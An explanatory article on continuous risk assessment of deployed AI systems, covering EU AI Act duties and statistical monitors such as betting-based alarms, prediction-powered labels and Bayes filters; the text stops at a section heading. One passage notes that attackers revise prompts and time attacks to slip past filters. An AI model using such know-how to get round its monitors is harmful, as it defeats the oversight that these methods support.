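# Continuous risk assessment for AI systems in operation

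## What continuous risk assessment is and how it can be judged

Continuous risk assessment means repeatedly estimating the risk of an AI system while people are using it, with new evidence each time. The gap between estimates may be milliseconds, as in a driverless car, or months, as in the risk reports that some AI developers publish. In a point-in-time assessment, by contrast, somebody tests the system, usually before release, and does not revise the resulting estimate in light of what happens afterwards. CSIRO's *Extensible, Adaptive and Dynamic RAI Risk Assessment*, a guidance page from Australia's national science agency, describes current practice as often "done-once-and-forget" and calls that inadequate for systems that are highly uncertain or that keep learning in use.

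### Risk, hazard and incident

Risk here means the expected amount of harm. List the ways a use of the system can turn out, give each outcome a probability p and a loss L, multiply, and add up the results:

R = E[L] = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

Suppose a tool reads chest X-rays and only two outcomes matter. Either the tool reads the scan correctly, and the loss is zero, or it misses a tumour, and the patient loses 200 days of healthy life on average. If it misses a tumour in one scan out of 1,000, the risk per scan is 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 200 = 0.2 days. The hospital then buys a new scanner whose images the tool reads less accurately, and misses rise to three in 1,000. The risk is now 0.6 days per scan, even though the tool has not changed.

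An expected value does not show how frequent or severe the mistakes are. A tool that makes a two-day mistake in every tenth scan also has a risk of 0.2 days, but a hospital might reasonably treat it quite differently from one that makes rare, grave mistakes. Total risk also grows with volume, even when the risk per case stays the same. *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System*, a training text on data protection hosted by the European Commission, points out that an error level may be acceptable at a thousand inferences a day and unacceptable at a million.

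The EU's AI Act, as reproduced with annotations in Springlex's *Article 9 Risk management system*, defines risk as a "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity, without requiring that the two be multiplied.

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, even if none has occurred yet. An incident is an event in which harm occurred or nearly occurred. In the hospital, the mismatch between scanner and tool is a hazard from the day of installation, and the first missed tumour is an incident, which may not be discovered until a year later. Counting incidents is therefore a slow way to find out about risk, and a count of zero is weak evidence of safety. If 1,000 independent cases pass without harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 0.3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, requires the assessor to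 state remaining risk as an upper bound or openly decline to estimate it, so that it is never treated as zero by default.

### The loop and its three speeds

Every version of continuous assessment runs the same loop: observe, estimate, compare with a limit, act. At step t a monitor (any procedure that turns a stream of observations into a risk estimate or an alarm) takes in a new observation x and recomputes the expected harm given everything so far:

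Rₜ = E[L | x₁, …, xₜ]

If Rₜ exceeds a preset limit, it must trigger a response, such as the car braking, the software withholding a reply, a doctor taking over the reading, or the company withdrawing the model. A number like Rₜ is called a dynamic risk score because the monitor recomputes it as conditions or behaviour change. Some monitors only raise an alarm, without estimating the risk.

The monitor rarely observes harm directly, so it relies on a signal, an imperfect measurement such as a classifier's probability that an output is safe. The true outcome of a case is its label, which comes late or never. For the X-ray tool, the label might be a biopsy result months later. Much of the difficulty of continuous risk assessment comes from this gap between signals and labels.

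An alarm also reveals little about causes. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a probabilistic model of risk, separates monitoring, estimation and regulation (adjusting the system in response), and finds that earlier work generally handles them one at a time. Methods that detect a crossed threshold do not establish whether the data, the hardware or the model caused the rise in risk. An operator with only the alarm can switch the system off but has little information for repairing it.

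The loop runs fastest when it covers single actions, taking milliseconds to seconds. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) estimates risk for autonomous vehicles, whose control systems often have deadlines of tens of milliseconds. The risk calculation took 0.3 milliseconds on average, not counting the monitors that feed it. That is too fast for a person to check anything or for labels to arrive, so the estimate depends entirely on signals and on a model that engineers built in advance.

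Over days to weeks, the unit being assessed is a stream of cases, such as all the scans a hospital read this month, and the monitor detects whether the error rate has risen. Medicine needs this kind of monitoring. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes checks on deployed tools as often manual and sporadic, and cites a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for post-deployment surveillance.

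Over months, an organisation reviews everything it knows about a system, including incidents, new test results and reports of attacks. Experts at a workshop summarised in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reached no consensus on how often to do this, but they generally agreed that changes in the evidence should trigger an update, rather than the calendar alone. Their examples included the release of a much more capable model and a newly documented kind of attack campaign. *R-BED* turns a similar idea into a procedure. Each piece of evidence has a validity period, and assessors review it when the period ends or when something it depends on changes, whichever comes first. On this view, continuous assessment does not mean rerunning every test all the time. *R-BED* presents the procedure as a proposal, and the benefit of its way of allocating monitoring effort as a hypothesis.

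The slow loops check the fast one. For example, a car's risk score might be based on emergency brakes failing once in a hundred activations. If that figure is wrong, weeks of fleet records can reveal the error, but nothing on board can detect it within milliseconds.

### Why a single assessment goes out of date

Most evaluation of AI systems still happens before deployment, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), but the system in use comes to differ from the one tested as users and their inputs change. Statisticians call a change in the cases a system handles a distribution shift, which is harmful if performance falls and benign otherwise. The training text on data protection describes a hypothetical university that starts teaching courses in Chinese while its software for predicting student performance ignores language skills. The software would then give a misleadingly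 good forecast for a gifted mathematician who cannot follow the lectures. People also use systems in ways nobody planned for, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* gives Microsoft's Tay chatbot of 2016 as an example.

The model itself may also change. Many companies build products on a model that another company runs. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business systems, warns that a product that passes its tests today may fail tomorrow because the provider updated the model without notice. The guide adds that the same evaluation of the same system can return different scores on different days. A drop in the score may therefore mean that the system got worse, or it may be noise, and a monitor needs a statistical way to tell the two apart.

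Risk also changes when the tools and documents around the model change. A chatbot that could only talk may gain the power to send email or read private files, which raises the possible loss from an error even if the error rate stays the same. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends treating every model update as a security event and checking after each change whether the old safeguards still hold. It also describes how attackers adapt by watching what fails, revising their prompts, and waiting for maintenance windows. This adaptation is the hardest kind of change to assess because it responds to the defences. Past attack frequencies can become a poor guide once somebody finds a way around a filter.

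*The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) uses exponential decay to represent how evidence ages, but only as a heuristic for the fact that it ages at all. This caution is warranted because, although a smooth curve suits slow drift in users or inputs, a model update can make last week's test useless overnight, and a test of an unaltered system may stay valid for a long time. For abrupt changes, *R-BED*'s rule of tying each piece of evidence to what it depends on seems to fit better.

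### Origins in safety engineering

Engineers faced the same problem with machines before chatbots. *Safety Assurance Strategies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wardziński, 2008) contrasts two ways of making a self-driving vehicle safe. Designers can work out dangerous sequences of events in advance and build barriers against them, or they can build a vehicle that assesses the risk of each action available to it and picks the safest. Wardziński called the second approach dynamic risk assessment.

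The argument for the dynamic approach is partly about cost. Weiss and Trapp (2019), in *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems*, argued that static methods force designers into such strict worst-case assumptions that development at a reasonable cost becomes impossible. For example, a car that must always assume ice has to drive slowly even in summer. The dynamic approach is more flexible, but it depends on the vehicle's own perception and prediction, as Wardziński's account already implied. If the sensors miss a pedestrian, the risk score stays low when it should be highest.

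A second line of work began with the bow-tie diagram, a drawing of how an accident could happen. Threats are on the left, the event at which control is lost is in the middle, and consequences are on the right. Barriers on either side of the middle event may stop the sequence. The frequency of an accident is the frequency of a threat multiplied by the probability that each barrier fails. Suppose a car meets an obstruction 10 times in 1,000 hours, its steering software fails to avoid one obstruction in 10, and its emergency brakes fail one time in 100. That gives 10 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.01 collisions per 1,000 hours, or one in 100,000 hours.

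The diagram is static once drawn. *Dynamic risk analysis using bow-tie approach* (Khakzad, Khan and Amyotte, 2012) updates it in two ways. It revises the probabilities of the initiating failures in response to changes in physical quantities such as pressure, and it periodically updates the failure probabilities of the barriers with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief using data. In the car example, suppose the engineers' initial belief about the brakes carries the weight of 100 past activations with one failure. The fleet then records 100 more activations, with four failures. Under the standard model for such counts, the updated estimate is (1 + 4) / (100 + 100) = 2.5%, and the expected collision rate rises to one in 40,000 hours.

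Multiplying in this way assumes that the barriers fail independently, as Hartsell and colleagues state for their own bow-tie method. Fog that blinds a camera used for both steering and braking would violate this assumption, unless the model makes both failure probabilities depend on the fog. Their method lets each probability vary with weather, faults and monitor readings, but only with those the designers included.

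*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) extended the idea from numbers to arguments. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a defined setting. The paper proposed revising that argument throughout the system's life and gave an example from aviation. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) later linked measurements of safety performance to the parts of the safety case. A decade after the original proposal, *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025), a paper on robots that work beside people, still found few practical applications.

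### The duty in EU law

The European Union's AI Act requires continuous risk assessment for the systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 9*, as published on the European Commission's website, obliges providers to run risk management as a "continuous iterative process" throughout a system's life. They must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, estimate the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse, evaluate any further risks revealed by data from actual use, and take measures to address these risks. The remaining risk must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The article sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk and does not specify how often reviews must take place.

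Providers gather the data from actual use under a related duty in the European Commission's *Article 72*. They must follow a written monitoring plan to collect and analyse information on the system's performance over its lifetime, so that they can evaluate whether it still complies. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template for the plan.

As of December 2026 these duties have had little practical effect, because European Union lawmakers postponed the high-risk requirements that were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the change because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 9 now applies from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article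 72 belongs to a chapter that the postponement does not name, so by the wording of ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that decide which systems are high-risk have been postponed, and so have the requirements against which a provider would check compliance. Most of the standards are still missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management.

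The European Union's amended rules also leave a gap in coverage, because a type of system already on the market before the relevant date can stay outside the high-risk requirements until its design changes significantly. New users, new inputs and new attacks do not count as design changes, though they are much of the reason for assessing continuously. Data protection law fills part of the gap. According to the training text, if a system's accuracy degrades after deployment, the organisation processing personal data must already act to prevent harm to the people concerned.

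### Tests of a good assessment

A continuous assessment can still be wrong every time. Six measures help to show whether it is, and a chatbot with a monitor that flags unsafe replies can illustrate most of them. Suppose the chatbot sends 10,000 replies a day, of which 100 are unsafe.

The detection rate, which statisticians call power, is the share of unsafe cases that the monitor flags. If it flags 80 of the 100, the rate is 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of safe cases (or of safe periods, for a monitor that watches a stream) in which it raises an alarm. If it flags 198 of the 9,900 safe replies, the rate is 2%. Even at that rate, fewer than three in ten of the 278 alarms that the staff receive are real. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns that such false alarms lead to alert fatigue and may mask real incidents. Neither rate means much alone, since a monitor that flags every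 reply detects 100% of the unsafe ones.

Detection delay is the time or number of steps between the start of a problem and the alarm. If an update on Monday makes the chatbot give dangerous advice about medicines and the alarm comes on Thursday, the delay is three days, or 30,000 replies. Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay.

A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of harm, so that one in ten replies scored 0.1 turns out to be harmful. Multiplying a score by a loss gives an expected harm only if the score is calibrated. Calibration alone is not enough, because a monitor that gave every reply a score of 0.01 would be perfectly calibrated on this chatbot but could not distinguish safe replies from unsafe ones.

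Predictive validity is how well a score predicts later harm in real use. In a partial example, Hartsell and colleagues found that their risk estimates correlated strongly with collisions across 600 simulated runs. This supports the score inside the simulator, but only indirectly on a road.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the risk it is named for and not something easier to measure. A monitor that reacts to alarming words would flag a nurse's question about overdoses and pass a politely worded recipe for poison. Some ethical principles are hard to measure, which CSIRO lists as a drawback of its own recommendation. A score may also predict well for the wrong reason. If a hospital's risk score mostly reflects which ward a patient is in, it may predict harm accurately for years and then fail when the hospital reorganises its wards.

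## Mathematical guarantees for alarms raised from a stream of data

A standard statistical test limits false alarms for a single look at the data. Suppose a hospital uses a tool that sorts scans by urgency, and every Monday staff test at the usual 5% level whether the previous week's error rate was too high. Even if the tool never changes, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that daily tests make a false alarm nearly certain.

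Pooling all the data so far, instead of using only the latest week's, slows the build-up of false alarms but does not stop it. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) showed this with simulated yes-or-no data whose true average was 0.6. As the sample grew to 1,000, they repeatedly computed an ordinary lower bound on the average, designed to be wrong at most 10% of the time. The bound met that limit at any one sample size fixed in advance, but the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

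An operator can instead divide the 5% among the tests. Fifty-two weekly tests would get about 0.1% each, but monitoring must then end after a year. If monitoring has no fixed end, the shares must shrink, for example in proportion to 1/i² for the i-th test. The first test then gets about 3% and the 52nd about 0.001%, so each later test needs stronger evidence to raise an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that bounds corrected in this way were looser than the ones they recommend, because the correction does not account for the tests sharing most of their data.

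### A bet against safety

The alternative is a bound that holds at all times simultaneously, however often anyone checks. Statisticians call such bounds anytime-valid. They are easiest to understand as bets against the claim that nothing is wrong.

Suppose a hospital tolerates errors in 10% of the scans its AI system sorts. An imaginary gambler who suspects a higher error rate starts with $1. She loses 10% of her money on each correctly sorted scan and gains 90% on each error. If the true error rate is exactly 10%, her money changes on average by a factor of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.9 = 1 per scan, so the game is fair. If the rate is lower, she loses on average. In both cases, the chance that she ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20. If that chance were higher, she could plan to stop at $20 and expect to leave with more than $1, which is impossible in a fair or losing game. The hospital can therefore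 sound an alarm when she reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever sounding a false one, even if it checks after every scan for decades.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, write the gambler's wealth after t cases as

Mₜ = (1 + λ₁(z₁ − ε)) × (1 + λ₂(z₂ − ε)) × … × (1 + λₜ(zₜ − ε))

Here z is the loss in each case (1 for an error, 0 otherwise), ε is the tolerated risk, and λ is the stake, which was 1 in the example. The stake may change from case to case as long as it depends only on earlier outcomes. If the alarm is raised only when the wealth reaches 1/δ, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, by Ville's inequality. Statisticians call this record of wealth an e-process.

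If the error rate rises to 20%, the gambler's money typically grows by about 4.5% a scan and reaches $20 after about 70 scans. The speed depends on how far the new risk r lies above the limit. With the best possible stake, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

h(r) = r ln(r/ε) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − ε))

per case. For 20% against a limit of 10%, that is 0.044. For rare harms it is tiny. If the chest X-ray tool's misses rise from a tolerated one in 1,000 scans to three, h is 0.0013, a twentyfold gain takes about 2,300 scans, and by that time the tool will have missed about seven tumours. Even this assumes that the hospital learns of each miss at once.

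The same game gives a running estimate of the risk. The gambler bets against every possible error rate at the same time, and the operator rules out a rate once she has multiplied her money by 20 against it. The lowest rate not ruled out is a lower bound on the true one. The bounds computed after each case form a confidence sequence, and the chance that even one of them is too high is at most 5%.

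These guarantees limit only false alarms. Timans and colleagues prove that their test will eventually detect a lasting violation, but they do not bound how long that will take. If the monitor has raised no alarm, the system may be safe, or it may be unsafe with the evidence still accumulating.

### A test that ignores harmless change

Podkopaev and Ramdas built their alarm from two bounds. They begin with the claim that the alarm is supposed to refute, the null hypothesis, which is that the model's risk in use exceeds its original risk by no more than a tolerance chosen in advance:

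H₀: risk in use ≤ original risk + tolerance

Nobody knows either risk exactly. The operator calculates an upper bound, U, on the original risk by adding a margin for sampling error to the error rate on labelled cases held back before release. In one of the paper's simulations, 1,000 held-back cases required a margin of about 2.5 percentage points. If the hospital's sorting tool got 8% of such a sample wrong, U would be about 10.5%. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the alarm line would be about 15.5%.

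The operator computes a lower bound L on the risk in use from a confidence sequence and updates it after each labelled case or batch. The alarm sounds as soon as L > U + tolerance.

If the risk has not risen by more than the tolerance, L can cross the alarm line only if L was at some point above the true risk in use, or if U was below the true original risk. If each of these mistakes has a chance of at most 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. However, the alarm may never detect some increases larger than the tolerance. For example, if the tool's true original error rate was 8%, a rise to 15% is beyond the tolerance but still under the alarm line. A larger held-back sample narrows the range of increases that can be missed this way.

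The test ignores benign shifts because its hypothesis involves only losses, not inputs. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) describes a model trained on Californian census data to predict income. Inputs from Washington, D.C., and South Dakota differed from California's by comparable amounts, so an alarm based on inputs alone would have treated the two places alike. However, the model's error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

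Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean pictures of handwritten digits, then fed it pictures that were blurred, had a zigzag drawn across them, or had the digit moved off-centre. With the tolerance set at 10 points, only moving the digit consistently set off the alarm, although it is arguably the mildest of the three distortions to a human eye. With photographs and a tolerance of 5 points, only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently did harm. They also tried an older kind of betting test, which looks for any change in the stream of data, and found that it behaved much the same under a slow harmless drift as under a slow harmful one.

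The proof holds under two conditions. First, the loss must have a fixed upper limit, so the proof covers error rates but not uncapped financial losses. Errors can carry different weights, so that a missed emergency counts for more than a needless rush, but somebody has to choose the weights and the maximum. Second, the cases must be independent, though their distribution may drift. Timans and colleagues drop the independence requirement.

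### Many synthetic labels and a few true ones

The test needs true labels, and these cost money. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, stretch a small number of them by adding synthetic labels, which are the answers of a second model treated as if they were correct. The second model will be wrong in some cases, so the method uses the true labels to measure and remove its bias. In its simplest form the estimate is

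risk ≈ synthetic error (unlabelled cases) + [true error − synthetic error] (labelled cases)

Suppose the hospital has 10,000 scans without true labels, and the sorting tool was wrong on 8% of them according to the second model's answers. Doctors have also reviewed 200 other scans. The tool was wrong on 24 of these (12%) according to the doctors, and on 18 (9%) according to the second model. The second model therefore underestimates the error rate by 3 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 8% + 3% = 11%.

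The combined estimate is more precise than the doctors' 12% alone because the doctors and the second model give the same result on most scans. The doctors' figure comes from 200 scans and has a standard error of about 2.3 points. If the two differ on only ten of those scans, with eight errors found only by the doctors and two flagged only by the second model, the standard error of the combined estimate is about 1.6 points. A bad second model makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, because the model's average error is added once and subtracted once.

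Zhang and colleagues therefore let the operator turn the synthetic labels up or down. They multiply both synthetic terms by a weight η, so that η = 0 means true labels only and η = 1 gives the formula above. The least noisy choice is

η = Cov(u, ũ) / ((1 + n/N) Var(ũ))

where u is the true loss, ũ the synthetic loss, n the number of labelled cases and N the number of unlabelled ones. For the hospital this comes to about 0.9. To keep the guarantee, the operator must set η from earlier data, just as the gambler must fix her stake before she sees the outcome.

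The rest of the method follows Podkopaev and Ramdas. It computes an upper bound on the original risk and a lower bound on the risk in use, and raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerance. However, the corrected estimate for a single step can lie anywhere between −η and 1 + η, whereas a true error rate lies between 0 and 1. With η = 1 the range triples, and a wider range loosens the bound. The synthetic labels therefore speed up the alarm only if they reduce the noise enough to make up for the wider range.

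In the experiments, synthetic labels made the alarm come sooner, though not by much. The monitor received one true label and 15 unlabelled cases per step. When Zhang and colleagues gradually corrupted photographs with noise, the risk passed its limit at step 600. The alarm came at about step 760 with synthetic labels and at about step 800 with true labels alone, so the delay shrank by a fifth. The monitor needed 40 fewer true labels but used more than 11,000 synthetic ones. When the monitored model supplied the synthetic labels itself, under a different measure of loss, the alarm came at about step 760 with synthetic labels and about step 790 without them.

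A second task was closer to how companies use chatbots. A small language model answered questions, and from step 200 the researchers gave it harder ones. The risk passed its limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with synthetic labels and step 530 without them. The gain depended on the labelling model. With η fixed at 1, the average alarm came at step 528 with the weakest labeller tested, which was hardly an improvement, and at step 461 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. Adapting η moved these to 509 and 450. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and a current one might do better.

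The false alarm rate in the question-answering task stayed below its target throughout, as the theorem guarantees. But the targets were generous, since Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm unless they specified otherwise. A hospital that insisted on 5% would wait longer for an alarm under either method.

### Which cases get labels, and when

The correction works only if the labelled cases are a random sample of the same stream as the unlabelled ones, but hospitals and companies often review the cases that look suspicious. Suppose the doctors had picked 200 scans that already seemed wrong, and found an error rate of 30% where the second model found 15%. The correction would be 15 percentage points, which would raise the estimate to 23%, more than twice the true figure. Reviewing only easy cases would make the estimate too low, and the monitor would not raise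 an alarm.

Random sampling can give some cases a higher chance of being audited than others. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) treats a related problem, choosing the best of several services from easily obtained scores and occasional audits. Its method divides each audited correction by the probability that the case would be audited. If the hospital reviews every suspicious scan and one in 50 of the others, each correction from the second group counts 50 times. The resulting estimate is unbiased, but the operator must record the probability when requesting the audit. A single correction with a weight of 50 can also move the estimate a long way, so very small probabilities produce loose bounds.

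Some guarantees still hold when labels arrive late. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* shows this for delayed audit results, and *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves a similar result for betting, provided the delay is unrelated to the outcome. The operator counts each label when it arrives rather than when the case occurred, and fixes the stake before each batch comes in.

That condition often fails in medicine. A doctor who sees the patient may discover the same afternoon that a scan was wrongly marked urgent, but a scan wrongly marked routine may go unnoticed for months, until the patient returns with symptoms. The early labels then include too few of the dangerous errors, and the alarm comes late. A complaints system has the opposite bias, because unhappy customers write at once and satisfied ones may never write. Treatment can also change the label, as when a correct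 warning leads doctors to prevent the illness it predicted.

Some labels never arrive. If they are missing at random, the operator simply has less evidence. Zhang and colleagues also consider labels that arrive only at every k-th step, and fill the gaps with a bound computed from unlabelled data. On images, this raised alarms earlier than using labels alone, but the bound depends on an assumption that nobody can check without labels.

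### The cost of scarce labels

How slow must a monitor be if it can afford only a few labels? Imagine a label for every hundredth case. If the risk jumps just after a label, 99 cases go by before the next one. Cao proves that no cleverer timetable avoids this wait, as long as the rule for requesting labels looks only at earlier labels. In the worst case the detection delay is at least about

ln A / h(r) + 1/b

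cases, where b is the share of cases labelled while all is well and A sets the strictness on false alarms: the chance of one within the first m cases is at most m/A. The two costs add up because they come one after the other. Until the first label after the change arrives, the monitor's records could equally well come from a safe system. From then on, evidence builds up at a rate of at most h(r) per case.

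If the risk is 20%, the limit is 10% and A = 10,000, gathering enough evidence takes about 200 cases, even if every label is free. Labelling one case in 100 adds about 100 cases to the delay, and labelling one in 1,000 adds about 1,000, so with very few labels nearly all the delay is spent waiting for them. These figures are rough because the formula is exact only asymptotically.

Cao avoids this problem by using the inputs, which the operator sees at no cost. A noticeable change in the inputs triggers intensive labelling, and the decision to raise the alarm is based only on the labels. For one simple model of a harmful shift, Cao proves that this removes the wait almost entirely. In simulations, the delay stayed near 1,300 cases as the label budget fell, while the delay for the fastest of 12 label-only rules rose from 4,692 cases to 20,601. On the census data, with labels for 1% of cases,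 Cao's method detected harmful shifts in income prediction after 1,063 to 2,030 cases on average. The best of three label-only rules took about three and a half times as long at that budget, and 12 to 13 times as long with labels for 0.2% of cases.

The trigger fails when the risk rises but the inputs stay the same. Cao simulated this for a model that predicts travel times, at a budget of 0.2%. The trigger raised no alarm within 200,000 cases in any of the 500 runs, whereas a label-only rule missed the change in two runs and a combination of both missed it in 49. The trigger can also request too many labels after a benign shift. In Washington, where the income model had become more accurate, it requested more than 99% of all labels. The budget holds only while conditions resemble the original ones, so a hospital could use up its reviewers' time on a harmless change.

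### Late shifts and the running average

When conditions drift, Podkopaev and Ramdas measure what they call the running risk. It is the average expected loss over all cases since deployment, with equal weight for each:

R⁽ᵗ⁾ = (1/t) × (E[loss in case 1] + … + E[loss in case t])

Zhang and colleagues use the same average over time steps, so old successes dilute new failures. After 100 weeks at an error rate of 5% and 10 weeks at 15%, the running risk is (100 × 5 + 10 × 15) / 110 = 5.9%. If the original risk was 5% and the tolerance is 5 points, the running risk does not reach 10% until the bad period has lasted 100 weeks. Until then, the null hypothesis is true and no alarm is due, however exact the bounds are. Zhang and colleagues defend the choice by saying they want to detect persistent degradation. But a hospital cannot use a running average to judge whether the tool is safe this month.

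Timans and colleagues test the current risk instead. Their null hypothesis is that the expected loss stays within the limit at every step, so ten bad weeks violate it no matter what came before. But a long safe period still slows their test. Suppose the gambler bets a fixed stake that the error rate is above 10%. If the true rate is 5% for 1,000 scans, she loses almost all her money, and after the rate rises to 20% she needs about 1,500 scans just to get back to the dollar she started with. Timans and colleagues reduce this problem by letting her sit out when the average loss so far is below the limit, but then she also starts betting late. In their analysis, the detection delay grows with the time before the change.

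They shorten it with a sliding window that counts only the most recent observations. A short window reacts faster but, as they acknowledge, can raise the chance of a false alarm. In a test with images, they mixed in a growing share of pictures of a kind the model had never seen. The plain running average followed the true risk well but gave many false alarms. The betting test kept its guarantee but took longer to raise an alarm. On satellite pictures from the last five years of a 16-year collection, the betting test had the shortest delays of the methods that controlled false alarms. These comparisons used the running average without the confidence bound that Podkopaev and Ramdas put around it.

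Timans and colleagues monitored many decision thresholds at once. Their guarantee holds for each threshold over time, but not for an operator who switches to the best-looking threshold at every step. The same caution applies to threshold monitors for language models.

Another way to handle late shifts is to start a new test at every step. Each time, a new gambler enters with $1, and the alarm sounds when the gamblers' combined wealth reaches $1/α. The gambler who enters just after the change has no earlier losses to recover. *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) proves that, for a method of this kind, the average delay is at most that of a test started at the moment of the change, if the data before and after the change are independent.

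In return, the operator gives up the limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Because new money comes in at every step, a false alarm will usually happen eventually, and the guarantee is only that the average time until the first one is at least 1/α steps. With α = 5%, that is 20 steps, or 20 weeks for a weekly test. A hospital that accepts one false alarm in ten years of weekly tests needs an α of about 0.2%.

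A long average time to a false alarm can also hide a high chance of an early one. In an example adapted from Cao, a monitor has a 99% chance of sounding at the first step and otherwise stays silent for a million steps. Its average time to a false alarm is about 10,000 steps. Operators should therefore also ask for a limit on false alarms within a stated period, which Cao's alarm rules provide.

Farran's method keeps the stronger guarantee and still allows for late changes. It divides one dollar among all possible starting times, giving a start at step τ a share of 1/(τ(τ + 1)), which is half for the first step and a sixth for the second. Gamblers who start later have less money and so need larger gains. One who enters at the hundredth scan must multiply her stake by 202,000, where the first gambler in the hospital example needed a factor of 20. But wealth grows exponentially, so at an error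 rate of 20% against a limit of 10%, she would need only about 280 scans instead of 70. For a system that will run for years, restarting seems better if the operator can tolerate an occasional false alarm, and Farran's weights seem better if each false alarm is very expensive.

Farran uses the weights to monitor a model's calibration. The monitor compares each new outcome with all earlier ones and looks for a change in the pattern, so it raises no alarm if the model was badly calibrated from the start and stays equally bad. The signal also fades after a change, because the new pattern gradually becomes part of the record used for comparison. If the monitor does not raise an alarm soon after the change, it may never raise one.

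### Alarms without labels

Some recent methods use no labels from deployment. Zhang and colleagues describe one, published by Schirmer and colleagues in 2025, that replaces the true loss with a proxy computed from the input and the model, such as the model's own uncertainty. The false alarm guarantee then requires that the cases the proxy wrongly marks as bad in use do not outnumber those it wrongly marked before release plus the bad cases it misses in use. The operator cannot check this without the missing labels. If a new scanner produced grainier images, for example, the tool might become less certain without becoming less accurate, and the guarantee could fail. In the experiment with noisy photographs, this method raised no alarm within the period tested, although the risk had passed its limit.

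*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect changes in text and images. At each step, a learning program uses past data to guess how the stream may have changed, and turns the guess into a function that should score new cases higher than old ones. The monitor then bets that the next case will score above the average of a calibration set, a small collection of cases from before any change. The program may revise its guess any number of times but must never learn from the calibration set. On three datasets, one of them from a clinical AI scribe (software that drafts notes for doctors), the adaptive monitors detected changes faster than fixed ones at the same false alarm level. In one version, a language model proposes the guesses in words, so the alarm comes with a description of what changed.

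The guarantee here is weaker because it holds only in the limit as the calibration set grows, although 30 cases were enough in the experiments. The null hypothesis is that nothing has changed, so the monitor could raise an alarm over the Californian income model in Washington, where the model had improved, as readily as in South Dakota. An operator could still treat the alarm as a reason to start collecting labels, as Cao does with inputs.

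## Probabilistic models of hidden risk, and a proof about fixed safeguards

A betting test can warn a hospital that an AI tool's error rate has passed a limit, but it does not give the probability that the tool is faulty today or identify the cause. Some researchers therefore treat an AI system's condition as a hidden state, which a monitor cannot observe directly but can infer from the system's behaviour.

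Suppose the hospital's X-ray tool is either sound or degraded. Engineers assume that a sound tool has a 2% chance of degrading each week, and that once degraded it stays that way. They also assume that doctors overrule the tool unusually often in 60% of weeks when it is degraded and in 10% of weeks when it is sound. The hospital initially puts the probability that the tool is degraded at 5%.

Each week the monitor first predicts and then corrects. The prediction allows for new degradation: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.9%. If doctors then overrule the tool unusually often, Bayes' theorem gives

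0.069 × 0.6 / (0.069 × 0.6 + 0.931 × 0.1) = 31%

A second such week raises the probability to 74%, and a quiet third week lowers it to 57%. Engineers call this procedure a Bayes filter and the current set of probabilities a belief state. The belief state can be used to calculate expected harm. If a sound tool causes a loss of 0.2 days of healthy life per scan and a degraded one 0.6, the expected harm at a 74% probability of degradation is about 0.5 days per scan.

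However, these results depend on the assumed numbers. If doctors really overrule a sound tool in 30% of weeks, the same two bad weeks justify a belief of only 26%. The anytime-valid tests need no such assumptions.

If the hospital must also choose what to do, the problem becomes a partially observed Markov decision process, which consists of hidden states, actions, observations, the probabilities that connect them, and a loss for each action in each state. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with language models, explains that the belief state is all a decision-maker needs to keep from past observations. But finding the best course of action exactly is intractable in general, even over a fixed period, and no algorithm can always find it over an unlimited one, so practical systems approximate it.

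### A language model as the sensor

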